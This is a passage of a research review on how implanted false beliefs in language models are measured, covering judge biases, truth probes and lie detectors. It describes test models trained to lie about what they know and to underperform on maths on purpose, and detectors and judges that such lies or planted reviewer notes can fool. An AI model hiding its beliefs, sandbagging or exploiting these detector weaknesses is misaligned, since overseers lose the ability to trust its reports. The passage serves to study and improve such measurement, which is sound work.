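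The extreme cases are unlikely. When the original model refuses to answer, it probably doesn't know about the event. The trained model has read thousands of documents about the event, so some of its refusals may come from a habit of declining questions about recent events and may hide a belief. If so, the gap in belief would be somewhat larger than 52 points. But forcing both models to choose an answer could shrink the measured gap. Slocum and colleagues had picked surprising real events, so the false versions, in which these events never happened, often seemed more plausible. An original model that had to guess would often choose the false claim without believing it.

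Comparing the models only on questions that both answered doesn't solve the problem. With refusal rates of 20% and 50%, those questions would make up 30% to 50% of the test, and they might be the ones the original model already had an opinion on.

Sutradhar and Roger avoided unequal denominators by calculating every rate over all claim and question combinations. An ambiguous answer then stays in the total but doesn't count as belief. This makes the models easier to compare, though it can miss beliefs when a model gives vague answers or refuses to answer. For the example above, reporting all three shares would be least ambiguous: 72% belief, 8% disbelief and 20% no answer for the trained model, and 20%, 30% and 50% for the original.

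## Experiments on judges that hold the answers fixed

In studies of implanted beliefs, the judge has usually learned in training that the implanted claim is false. For example, it has learned that cakes bake at 350°F and that gravity follows an inverse square law. To test whether this affects the labels, researchers can have a judge grade the same answers several times, changing only the answer key. They can test the effect of the judge's prompt, or of the choice of judge, in the same way. If the measured rate changes while the answers stay the same, the graded model can't be the cause.

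### A judge that knows the answer key is wrong

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, gave 13 judges answer keys that were deliberately false. They took questions from four public datasets and replaced each official answer, called the reference, with a wrong one. One question, for example, asks what Iceland is made up of. The original reference is "volcanoes" and the swapped one is "glaciers". GPT-4o then wrote a full-sentence answer to match each reference, which gives four pairings to grade:

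| | Answer: volcanoes | Answer: glaciers |
|---|---|---|
| Reference: volcanoes | Correct | Incorrect |
| Reference: glaciers | Incorrect | Correct |

The judge's task was to grade against the reference, so it only had to compare two short texts. The researchers measured how much worse it did when the reference was false:

accuracy gap = accuracy with the original reference − accuracy with the swapped reference.

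Each accuracy covers one row of the table. A judge that always followed the reference would have a gap of zero, and one that gave every answer the same label would score 50% on each row.

Some swaps were plausible, like the glaciers. Others were random, with the new reference taken from another question that had the same type of answer, so that the University of California had 126 campuses instead of 10. Random swaps did the most damage on SciQ, a dataset of science questions:

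| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, randomly swapped reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

With the false references, GPT-4o and the ordinary version of Qwen3 did no better than always giving the same label. The version of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering did much better, and GPT-5's performance hardly changed. Larger models were not consistently better than smaller ones.

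The judges could do the task. The gap almost disappeared when the false reference was a wrong answer that the judge itself had given. It was wider when the false reference named someone famous than when it named someone obscure, and wider for facts that never change than for facts that change quickly. The judges therefore seem to depart from the reference most often when it contradicts something they have learned well.

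On SciQ with random swaps, GPT-4o accepted only 14.0% of the answers that matched the false reference. It rejected 85.5% of the true answers, which was correct because they contradicted the reference, but it was calling most answers of both kinds incorrect. The reasoning version of Qwen3 4B accepted 92.7% of the answers that matched the false reference, but also 76% of the true answers. It apparently accepted an answer if either the reference or its own knowledge supported it.

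### What this could do to a belief rate

Suppose that a belief study uses the implanted claim as the reference. An answer that matches it expresses the false belief, so GPT-4o's 14.0% becomes the judge's sensitivity and its 85.5% becomes the specificity. Putting the SciQ figures into the formula for the reported rate gives the following results for a trained model that never expresses the belief and for one that always does:

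| Judge | Random swap: never | Random swap: always | Plausible swap: never | Plausible swap: always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 14.0% | 6.3% | 60.5% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 76.0% | 92.7% | 22.3% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 25.4% | 94.4% | 5.8% | 97.2% |
| GPT-5 | 8.2% | 98.8% | 3.6% | 99.8% |

Whatever the trained model believed, the measured belief rate for absurd claims would be about 14% with GPT-4o as the judge and at least 76% with the small Qwen3 model.

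Lee, Hwang and colleagues did not test this inference. Their judges graded factual answers as correct or incorrect, and none of the answers came from a model with an implanted belief. Slocum and colleagues asked their judge which of two described worlds an answer fitted, so it never had to mark a false answer as correct. That wording may well reduce the conflict. Prompt wording does matter, since another widely used grading prompt widened GPT-4o's gap on SciQ from 48.7 to 74.3 points.

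If the inference holds, a judge like GPT-4o would also distort comparisons between claims. It would miss more expressions of belief when the claim contradicts a well-known, unchanging fact, so egregious claims would seem harder to implant than subtle ones even if training had implanted both equally well. Slocum and colleagues did find egregious claims harder to implant. Their judge, Claude 4 Sonnet, was not among the 13. Their open questions gave similar results to two-option choices, which don't need a judge, and this is some evidence that the judge didn't cause the difference.

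The researchers tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt to fix the problem. On SciQ with random swaps, an explicit instruction to rely only on the reference narrowed the gap from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Worked examples with swapped references made no difference. Asking for written reasoning widened the gap to 66.2 points, and taking a majority vote over several such responses left it at 65.4.

To see why, they read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and found that GPT-4o had overruled the reference in all of them. One reference gave Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o reasoned that the right answer was Shere Khan and marked the answer that matched the reference as incorrect. Reasoning did help with plausible swaps, and with the majority vote the gap fell from 22.0 to 11.8 points. But no prompt helped nearly as much as using GPT-5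 as the judge.

### Answers that commit more or less firmly

Belief also comes in degrees, and a judge has to detect them. "Cakes may come out better at 450°F" commits the model to less than "Cakes come out better at 450°F". In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges detect such differences in scientific claims. They made small edits to single sentences, such as deleting "may" or widening "in this basin" to "in all basins". Three people who didn't know which sentence in a pair had been edited decided whether the edit had made the claim go further than the evidence. Other edits changed only formatting, register or word order.

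Seven judges graded each sentence on a scale. The researchers turned the grades into verdicts, using a cut-off for each judge that left at least 90% of its verdicts unchanged after the harmless edits. On average, 94.5% of verdicts stayed the same after those edits, but only 31.9% changed when an edit altered the meaning. The judges detected 44.5% of the strengthened quantifiers and 21.0% of the removed hedges.

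Most of the seven judges were light, inexpensive models, and the best of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, caught 56% of the changes in meaning. They were also checking for exaggeration rather than belief. But a belief judge with the same weakness would give the same label to a claim hedged with "may" and a flat assertion, so training could make a model much more certain of a claim without changing its belief rate.

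### The labels in the judge's examples

A judge's prompt often contains a few worked examples, each with an answer and its correct label, and these examples have their own label balance. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested the effect of this balance on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model compared written answers about videos with a reference and accepted or rejected them. It graded 200 answers from each of two datasets, NExT-QA and MSVD-QA. The answers were the same in every condition, and only the four examples in the prompt changed. Two people labelled the same answers, and Claude Opus 4.7 settled their disagreements.

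| "Yes" labels among the four examples | NExT-QA: accepted | NExT-QA: false accepts / false rejects | MSVD-QA: accepted | MSVD-QA: false accepts / false rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 58.0% | 33 / 30 | 64.0% | 31 / 30 |
| Two | 55.5% | 40 / 42 | 61.5% | 35 / 39 |
| Two (another set) | 55.0% | 33 / 36 | 66.0% | 32 / 27 |
| Three | 86.0% | 66 / 7 | 83.0% | 52 / 13 |
| Human labels | 56.5% | | 63.5% | |

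With three "yes" examples, the judge accepted 86.0% of the NExT-QA answers, about 30 percentage points more than people did. Three "no" examples did not lower acceptance by a similar amount. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tended to accept answers, so "yes" examples reinforced this tendency while "no" examples had to overcome it. They did not record the judge's probabilities for "yes" and "no", which are needed to confirm this.

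The evidence comes from very few sets of examples. Only one set had three "yes" labels and only one had three "no" labels, and the same sets served both datasets. The set with three "yes" labels also differed in content, with more questions about the order of events and fewer about causes. Ahmad and colleagues give three reasons to think that the labels were responsible:

- The graded answers were identical, so better answers can't explain the rise.
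- The judge's scores differed by only about 9 points between types of question, too little to explain a jump of 20 to 30 points.
- With a single example in the prompt, "yes" examples gave higher scores than "no" examples, by 5.1 points on NExT-QA and 7.4 on MSVD-QA. One of the "yes" examples came from a set with the usual mix of questions.

The third reason is the most relevant, because the other two don't rule out that examples about the order of events make this judge more lenient. But that reason is based on only a few examples, and the answering model was also given them in that test, so its answers may have changed too. A set of examples with three "yes" labels and the usual mix of questions would settle the question.

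Balanced examples also made the judge look better than it was. With one balanced set, it mislabelled 69 of the 200 NExT-QA answers, but its false accepts and false rejects nearly cancelled out, so its acceptance rate was only 1.5 points below the human rate. Its sensitivity was 68% and its specificity 62%, so if only 10% of the answers had been acceptable, it would have accepted about 41% of all the answers.

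Researchers who write examples for a belief judge may also choose mostly clear expressions of the belief, since those best show what the judge should find. Ahmad and colleagues point out that worked examples are usually good cases, so many judges are used under the condition that inflated the scores. They recommend balancing the labels, and averaging over several sets of examples because a single set can mislead. Adding one example to the prompt raised measured accuracy on NExT-QA by 16.09 points with the first set they drew, but the average gain over five sets was 5.88 points, which could be due to chance.

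They link the judge's lean towards "yes" to agreeableness bias, which Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) described in *Beyond Consensus*. Judges with this bias accept most valid answers but reject fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. The Llama judge with three "yes" examples was just as agreeable, rejecting 21 (24%) of the 87 answers that people had rejected. Not all judges have this bias. GPT-4o had the opposite fault when the reference was false, and every large comparison includes both stricter and more lenient models.

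### Detailed prompts, rating scales and hints

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten recent models as judges of the same 600 answers to very hard exam questions. Each model was tested with three prompts of increasing detail and two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 60 designs. Average accuracy was 96.5%, and reasoning effort made no difference.

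That accuracy partly measures agreement among the judges. When at least 90% of the designs gave the same verdict, that verdict counted as the right answer, as happened on 553 of the 600 items. An error shared by nearly all the judges would therefore count as correct. A person decided the other 47 items, and on those, two designs that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time.

The prompts affected the kind of error more than the number. False accepts made up 81.3% of the errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. Because this judge is so accurate, the effect on the reported rate is small. If 3.5% of the labels are wrong, the reported rate is about 2.2 points too high with the short prompt and about 0.2 points too high with the long one. An error of two points hardly matters when half of the answers express the belief, but it would double a rate of 2%.

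Changing the judge model made a bigger difference. On the 124 items where the judges agreed almost unanimously, GPT-5.5's errors were all false rejects and Gemini 3.7 Flash's were all false accepts. An earlier Gemini model had written the answers, so Gemini 3.7 Flash may have been biased towards answers from its own model family.

The same researchers tested rating scales on about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 for toxicity, which people had rated from 1 to 7. The judges used scales of 1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, and the researchers converted all ratings to the 1 to 7 scale. The average rating was usually close to the human one, with a mean deviation of 0.11 points. But changing only the scale moved a judge's average by up to 0.93 points. Most of the error came from rating toxicity from −3 to 3, perhaps because zero looks like "neutral" when it means "moderately toxic".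 Longer prompts that defined the points on the scale reduced the error. A belief scale could have the same ambiguity, since a judge might read zero as "undecided" or as "no sign of the belief".

A prompt can also hint at the verdict. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied judges that could run code and inspect files to check whether an AI agent had completed a task. They added a false note that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the judge's. The note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Even a remark from someone who admitted only skimming the work overturned about 10%. In most of the two Claude judges' overturned verdicts, the judge had investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note.

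The stronger judges were no less susceptible to the note than the others. A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews cut the share of correct verdicts that Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts corrected after the note from 30% to 12%. Asserting a fault in the note had far more effect than asking the judge to check for it. Telling a belief judge that the answers come from a model trained to believe the claim could act as a similar hint, and the judge doesn't need that information to label an answer.

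### Position and length

Judges that compare two texts may favour whichever comes first or whichever is longer. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured both biases in 21 judges by showing them pairs of answers in both orders. Without position bias, each position would win half of the time, but one position won 69% of the time with Qwen3 8B and 62.5% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both judges were still highly consistent across repeated runs, scoring 0.992 and 0.988, where 1 means perfect agreement.

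This combination, which the researchers call a paradox, only means that the judges were reliable but not valid. They ran all judges at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so a biased judge mostly repeats its verdicts. They cite earlier work in which correcting for order raised judges' consistency from roughly 60% to 85%.

Position bias is smaller in stronger models but has not disappeared. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were within half a point of an even split, while GPT-5.4 was 8 points away and DeepSeek V3.2 was 9. The researchers turned reasoning off wherever a model offered it, so these models might do better in normal use. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found a similar trend on LLMBar, a difficult benchmark. Reversing the order of the answers changed 32% of Qwen3 1.7B's verdicts and 12% to 15% of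 those from four MiniMax models.

In a belief study, this bias could affect a judge that reads descriptions of a true world and a false one and decides which one an answer fits. The judge might tend to assign unclear answers to whichever world is described first. The size of this effect is unknown because the judges in the experiments compared answers rather than descriptions, but alternating the order of the descriptions would remove most of the risk.

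The evidence on length is less consistent. Studies from 2023 found that judges strongly favoured longer answers. Norman and colleagues report a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for every one of their 21 judges, which would make the bias negligible, but they used a single prompt and warn against generalising. Yang and colleagues tested length more directly by padding answers with harmless filler. Bias by their measure was much lower for the MiniMax models (about 0.13) than for Qwen3 1.7B (0.547), but not zero.

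The benchmark Norman and colleagues used, MT-Bench, gives another reason to doubt that length no longer matters. People had voted for the better answer in each pair, and Chen and colleagues could predict 67.4% of those votes from surface features such as length and formatting, without considering the content. The judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of the pairs that weren't ties, so their verdicts should correlate somewhat with those features even if the judges have no bias of their own. It is therefore surprising that the verdicts had almost no correlation with length, though this is possible if the predictions relied mostly on formatting.

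On MT-Bench, judges' raw agreement with people was 33.8 to 41.3 points higher than Cohen's kappa. Norman and colleagues attribute the difference to kappa's correction for chance. But with three balanced labels, chance agreement is about one third, so a raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of about 0.78, far above the 0.48 they describe as typical. The raw figure excludes pairs that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them, so part of the difference probably comes from ties that the judges failed to recognise. For a belief judge, ambiguous answers are the counterpart of ties, and excluding them can make agreement look just as high.

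### Replacing the judge, or adding more

Researchers often switch to a newer judge in the middle of a project. Yang and colleagues tested how this affects accuracy on four datasets. Moving from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46% to 62%, with a smaller gain on human votes from Chatbot Arena. No other upgrade within a model family produced a gain they could distinguish from chance, including the three updates from MiniMax M2 to M2.7. A different model came first on each of the three datasets of paired answers. Rankings also changed between datasets among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench but second from last on JudgeBench, which tests whether answers are objectively correct. A judge's accuracy on one task is therefore weak evidence about how it will label beliefs.

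The test most similar to a belief study is in *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), where judges decided what position a model had taken by the end of a conversation. Four leading models judged the same 300 conversations, and each pair disagreed on 10% to 22% of them. Most disagreements were over conversations on the border between a neutral position and a slight leaning. The choice of judge could therefore change the reported rate noticeably, but only if many answers fall near that border.

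Comparisons between models are safer. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three leading judges score answers from 32 models to 100 tasks. The judges ranked the models in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.99, but the correlation for single answers was only 0.72. Averaging over many answers removes most of the differences between judges, but not the errors they share. The researchers also found that giving judges the same scoring structure was enough to restore 62% of their total agreement, so agreement between judges with the same instructions comes partly from those instructions.

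Shared errors also limit what a jury of several judges can achieve. Yang and colleagues model the votes on a question as having a common probability q of being right, which varies from question to question:

q ~ Beta(ps, (1 − p)s), with s = 1/ρ − 1.

Here p is the accuracy of a single vote and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If a judge is right 80% of the time and its votes are independent, the majority of three votes is right 89.6% of the time. With ρ = 0.7, about the value measured when a MiniMax model voted repeatedly on LLMBar, the majority is right only 80.5% of the time. Predictions that accounted for this correlation were within 2 points of the actual results, whereas predictions that assumed independent votes were typically 8 or 9 points off.

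Asking the same judge again therefore adds very little. Combining different models can help more, although the mixed juries in this study also did worse than independent votes would have. In the rating experiment, Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged the scores of three models and cut the mean deviation from human ratings by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment. Some models rated too high and others too low, so their errors partly cancelled out. If all three models disagreed with the reference, their errors would not cancel out in this way.

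Yang and colleagues also let pairs of judges debate their verdicts. When Qwen3 1.7B debated a much stronger model, accuracy rose by up to 32 points between the first round and the final verdict. The debate may not have caused this rise. When the program could not read a first-round verdict, it recorded a vote for the first answer, and it didn't log how often this happened. A weak judge that often produced unreadable verdicts would have started with an artificially low score and then seemed to improve.

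A belief study can have the same problem if its program silently counts every unreadable label as "no belief". Ahmad and colleagues counted unreadable verdicts as rejections, but the ranking of their conditions did not change when they repeated the analysis without those verdicts.

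## Evidence from internal activations and lie detectors

Question wording and judges matter because researchers usually see only what a model writes. A probe uses the model's activations instead, so the model doesn't need to answer and no second model has to interpret the result. Probes still have similar versions of the same three sources of error. Researchers have to choose the text that the model reads, a probe mislabels some statements just as a judge does, and its training examples have their own label balance.

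### Training a truth probe

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long. To train a truth probe, researchers collect statements labelled true or false, run them through the model and record this list, h, at one layer, usually for the last token of each statement. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that

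P(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

is close to 1 for the statements labelled true and close to 0 for the rest. Finally, they check the probe on new statements and apply it to the claims they want to study.

The labels usually come from a reference work, so they record what the researchers hold to be true. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) criticise the assumption that the labels also record what the model has learned. For example, "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never came across Bissau in training may treat the statement as neither true nor false.

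This mismatch can make the better probe score lower. Suppose a model has false beliefs about 50 of 1,000 test statements. A probe that reads the model's beliefs perfectly will disagree with the labels on those 50 and score 95%. Another probe, which detects how often people repeat a claim, might score 97%, so a researcher who chooses by accuracy will choose the probe that doesn't measure belief.

One remedy is to keep only the statements that the model labels correctly. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, did this for emails. They asked the model whether each email was spam and kept the spam for which "Yes" scored higher than "No", and the ordinary mail for which it scored lower. Response bias in the model's yes/no answers can therefore affect which examples are kept. Because any margin was enough, spam that the model was undecided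 about could be kept if the model leans towards "yes". Tyagi and Heimersheim call this threshold permissive and plan to try a stricter one.

Filtering also removes every statement that the model gets wrong. The model's beliefs match the truth on all the remaining statements, so a good score on them can't show whether the probe detects truth or belief.

### A third class, neither true nor false

Most truth probes can only classify statements as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad argue that this leaves out a third possibility. They define a statement as true for a model if the model's knowledge supports it strongly enough, false if that knowledge supports its negation strongly enough, and neither if it supports neither one strongly enough. A score of 0.5 from an ordinary probe isn't enough to identify this third case, because it could mean that the model is undecided or that the probe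 doesn't work on this kind of statement.

They tested the idea on 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. For the third class they invented names that no model could have learned, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Their probe uses every token of a statement and gives a probability for each of the three classes. They compared it with two-class probes, which they allowed to abstain when the result was uncertain.

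The two-class probes often confidently labelled the invented statements true or false. The three-class probe made fewer such errors and worked better on topics outside its training data. Its results also showed that truth and falsehood were not exact opposites in the activations, which a single true–false scale would require. When asked directly, many models made a different error by overusing one label. Qwen 2.5 14B, for instance, called too many statements false. But some of the common probes did even worse than asking the models directly.

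The comparison favours the three-class probe, because the two-class probes had no invented statements in their training data. The third signal may also partly reflect the strange words in those statements. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that the invented statements need further validation. Obscure or disputed claims about real places would be a harder test.

They also checked whether the models use the directions that the probes found. If they do, pushing the activations towards "true" should raise the probability of the correct next words more than the probability of random ones. On their scale, this effect was 0.439 for the three-class probe and 0.411 for a two-class probe that generalised poorly. So a direction can influence what a model writes without being a reliable measure of what it believes.

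The third class matters in studies of implanted beliefs because a model may have no belief about an event after its knowledge cutoff. A two-class probe would have to label a claim about that event true or false even before the training that implants the belief. If the label changed after training, the model would seem to have reversed a belief when it had only acquired one.

Two follow-up studies used the three-class probe to study how stable beliefs are. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) relabelled invented or fictional statements as true, retrained the probe and counted how many actually true statements it no longer classified as true. Across 21 models, the median loss was below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for words. They then placed 100 of the relabelled statements before a multiple-choice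 question about a true statement. With invented statements about cities, the models stopped classifying just over half of the true statements as true. With fictional ones, such as a statement that places Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean, the loss was 27%.

The two tests changed different things, so they don't show that a model's internal beliefs are stable and only its answers change. Retraining the probe left the model and its activations unchanged, whereas the prompt gave the model 100 new statements to read. A fair comparison would apply the original probe to activations recorded after the model had read those statements.

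Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, look at stability within a model's own set of beliefs. A model might give strong support to "Oslo is in Norway" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes the first belief more fragile. For a believed claim P, they define

stability = share of the claims x, among those the model does not reject, for which P(P given x) > t,

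where t is the lowest probability of "true" among the claims that the probe counts as beliefs. To estimate the conditional probability, they apply a probe to sentences of the form "Given x, P."

The researchers then compared pairs of beliefs with similar probabilities but different stability, and had a simulated user object three times. The model's support for the less stable belief moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and topic, but the confidence interval for the difference was entirely above zero in only 11. The stability scores also depended on the probe and on how the researchers estimated the conditional probability, so scores from different probes can't be compared. The researchers therefore treat the probe's probabilities as estimates of belief, not direct observations.

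### What probes detect after implanting

Implanted claims are a useful test for probes because the model's belief should differ from the truth. Slocum and colleagues trained a standard truth probe on 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions, using activations from layer 35 of Llama 3.3 70B. They applied it to pairs of statements about the implanted claims. They counted a pair as implanted only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the true one as false.

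By this measure, both SDF and prompting succeeded for most kinds of claim, but not for egregious ones. Prompted models often abandoned their claims under pressure, however, so the standard probe can't distinguish beliefs that withstand objections from those that don't. This may be because it detects what the model treats as true in the current conversation, which either training or a system prompt can change.

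Slocum and colleagues then tried a stricter method. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics they had not implanted. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of these 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. If a single direction in the activations marks implanted falsehoods as false, this procedure has a good chance of finding it.

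It identified most of the implanted false claims but missed the most plausible ones, which were every false claim about events after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events.

This doesn't show that the model disbelieved the claims the probe identified. The researchers had labelled every implanted falsehood "false" when training the probe, whatever the model believed. The probe could therefore succeed by detecting any consistent difference between these claims and real knowledge. Including true implanted claims in the training rules out one such difference, that the false claims came from synthetic documents. When the researchers left the true implanted claims out, the probe found the false claims about earlier events more easily.

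Other differences may remain. Slocum and colleagues broke one probe down into simpler features and found that some responded to hypothetical scenarios and others to how normal a text seemed. The synthetic documents also used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked this up. Surprise is compatible with belief, since most people who know that the platypus lays eggs also find it odd.

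Failing to find a difference between the claims does not prove belief either. These probes used one layer of one small model and could detect only linear differences, so another layer or a more flexible classifier might still separate the claims.

### Counting words for "false"

Sutradhar and Roger had rewarded some of their models for high belief scores, so they needed a measure that the reward had not targeted.

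They used a Jacobian lens, a method that translates a model's activations at a middle layer into the words those activations make more likely. For each token, they took the ten highest-ranked words and counted how many meant "false", "wrong", "mistaken" or something similar in English or Chinese. This needs no statements labelled true or false, which avoids the label problem of truth probes, but it depends on the list of words. These are the average counts just after the model had read a claim in the special tag:

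| Model | Claim in the tag | Falsity words among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | True | 0.007 |
| Original Qwen3-8B | False | 0.534 |
| SDF on this claim | False | 0.006 |
| SDF on another claim | False | 0.324 |
| Trained to believe the tag | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to believe the tag | False | 0.013 |

The model trained to believe the tag reacted almost identically to true and false claims, which supports its behavioural scores. The version that had also received the reward gave similar results. Training might have changed the activations so much that the original lens no longer worked on them, so Sutradhar and Roger fitted a new lens to each trained model. With the new lenses, the gap between true and false claims was still at most 0.004.

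A further test used simple false statements in the system prompt, with and without the tag. The original model's count was 1.46 with the tag and 1.74 without it. The trained models' counts were close to zero with the tag, but they also fell to between 0.31 and 0.34 without it. Training had generally weakened the models' reaction to false statements in the system prompt, so a low count isn't specific to the claims they were supposed to believe.

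The readout also only partly matched the models' behaviour. The original model had the highest count and almost never maintained a false claim when a user objected, while the trained models had low counts and maintained false claims about half of the time. But within the model trained to believe the tag without the reward, the count had no relation to which claims the model maintained (a rank correlation of 0.03). The rewarded model was less likely to maintain claims with higher counts (−0.37). The readout is therefore better evidence about a model as a whole than about any one claim.

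A separate test suggests that ordinary SDF can also make a model more credulous. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional and measured the token probabilities of the answers. For invented names, such as a mineral called orrenite, the original model gave "real" an average probability of 0.8%. Across 25 models, each trained by SDF on a single false claim, the average was 34.3%. Some of the rise in belief after SDF may therefore come from a general readiness to accept unfamiliar things. Researchers can check for this by testing false claims unrelated to the training.

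### Test models that may not be lying

Lie detectors depend on belief even more directly. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. To test a detector, researchers need examples of lies, and often get them by training a model to say something false. A model trained to say that the sky is green may still believe that it is blue. But it may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or have learned the sentence as a reflex. In either of those last two cases the model isn't lying, so the detector is right not to flag the statement, but the test counts that as an error.

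Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of publicly available test models and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. The creators of three families had checked only the models' behaviour. A model in another family had learned to assume that the user was a woman and to deny knowing this, yet on new tasks it assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

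Many of these test models started from Llama 3.3 70B, whose answers about itself are unreliable. Even when the model had no special training, 17.5% to 20% of its answers to questions about each of four hidden behaviours were admissions, compared with at most 2.5% for two Qwen models.

Wrong labels limit the score of even a perfect detector. In one published test of lying under pressure, an automated check disagreed with the answer key on 34% of the samples labelled as lies. Cooney and colleagues are unsure how much this affected the results. If a third of the samples labelled as lies were honest answers, a perfect detector would flag only the other two thirds, and its balanced accuracy would be about 83%.

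To get better examples, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, each with one of seven hidden behaviours. One model, for instance, believes that the user is a woman. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons about the user's gender and chooses the feminine "allée". When asked directly what the user's gender is, it reasons that it knows but should deny it, and then does so.

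To check that the models held the beliefs, the researchers discarded any response in which the model's written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. They also tested some of the models on new tasks where the belief was relevant but not strictly necessary. Of the models with a belief about gender, the older Qwen version acted on it in 60% of cases and the newer one in 78%. Models trained to deliberately do badly at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new questions.

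Cooney and colleagues then tried three detectors that don't read the model's reasoning. The first is a probe whose readings are averaged over the model's answer. For the second, they asked the model "Did you lie in the last message?" and applied a probe to the activation at the "yes" or "no". For the third, they asked 50 unrelated yes/no questions and used the token probabilities of the answers. The table compares lies by the original Qwen models, which a system prompt instructed to lie, with lies by the 13 trained models. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.50 is chance.

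| Detector | Balanced accuracy: prompted → trained | AUROC: prompted → trained |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| Probe on "Did you lie?" | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The probe on the answer has an AUROC of 0.75, so it tends to rank lies above honest answers even though it looks useless by balanced accuracy. The problem is probably its threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests and which didn't suit the new questions. If the scores for lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. But researchers need already verified lies to find that threshold. Cooney and colleagues also found that a calibration error had inflated the published detection rate of an earlier version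 of this probe.

Training explains only part of the drop. When the researchers used a system prompt to make an ordinary Qwen model hide the user's gender, the probe on the answer and the unrelated questions both performed at about chance again. Both seem to fail on this kind of lie whether the model is trained or prompted to tell it. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, so its lower score on the trained models probably comes from the training.

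That probe also shows that activations depend on elicitation. Switching to the question "Were you being honest with that response?" lowered the median balanced accuracy across about 30 models only from 0.82 to 0.79. But accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.73 for DeepSeek V3.2, and it rose for some other models.

### Verifying a belief by reading the reasoning

The most successful detector was a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read each model's reasoning as well as its answer. Its balanced accuracy was 0.82 on the 13 trained models. But Cooney and colleagues had used the same kind of evidence to verify the beliefs, so the test favoured a judge that reads reasoning.

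Suppose a model tells 100 lies and its reasoning reveals what it actually believes in 60 of those cases. A judge catches 95% of those 60 lies but only 10% of the other 40, so it catches 61% overall. If the researchers keep only the lies they can verify from the reasoning, they will measure a detection rate of 95%.

Some circularity is hard to avoid, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Every verified lie is therefore one that some method could already detect. Using a different method for verification would help. The translation task partly does this, because the feminine "allée" is evidence of the belief even without the reasoning. Verification from reasoning has another weakness here. The models had learned the reasoning along with the answers, so a sentence such as "I know the user is female" could be part of a learned script.

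This selection doesn't fully explain the judge's score. On prompted lies, which the researchers had not filtered by reasoning, the judge scored 0.97 and 0.95 for the two original Qwen models, but only 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B, which isn't a reasoning model. The judge works well when a model writes its beliefs down, but a model whose reasoning concealed them would be much harder to catch. Activation-based detectors would be most useful for such a model, but its beliefs would also be the hardest for researchers to verify.

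Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other evidence. On prompted lies, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models. It is unknown whether this holds for trained lies, because the 13 models were all of similar size and capability.

### Training without labels on unbalanced data

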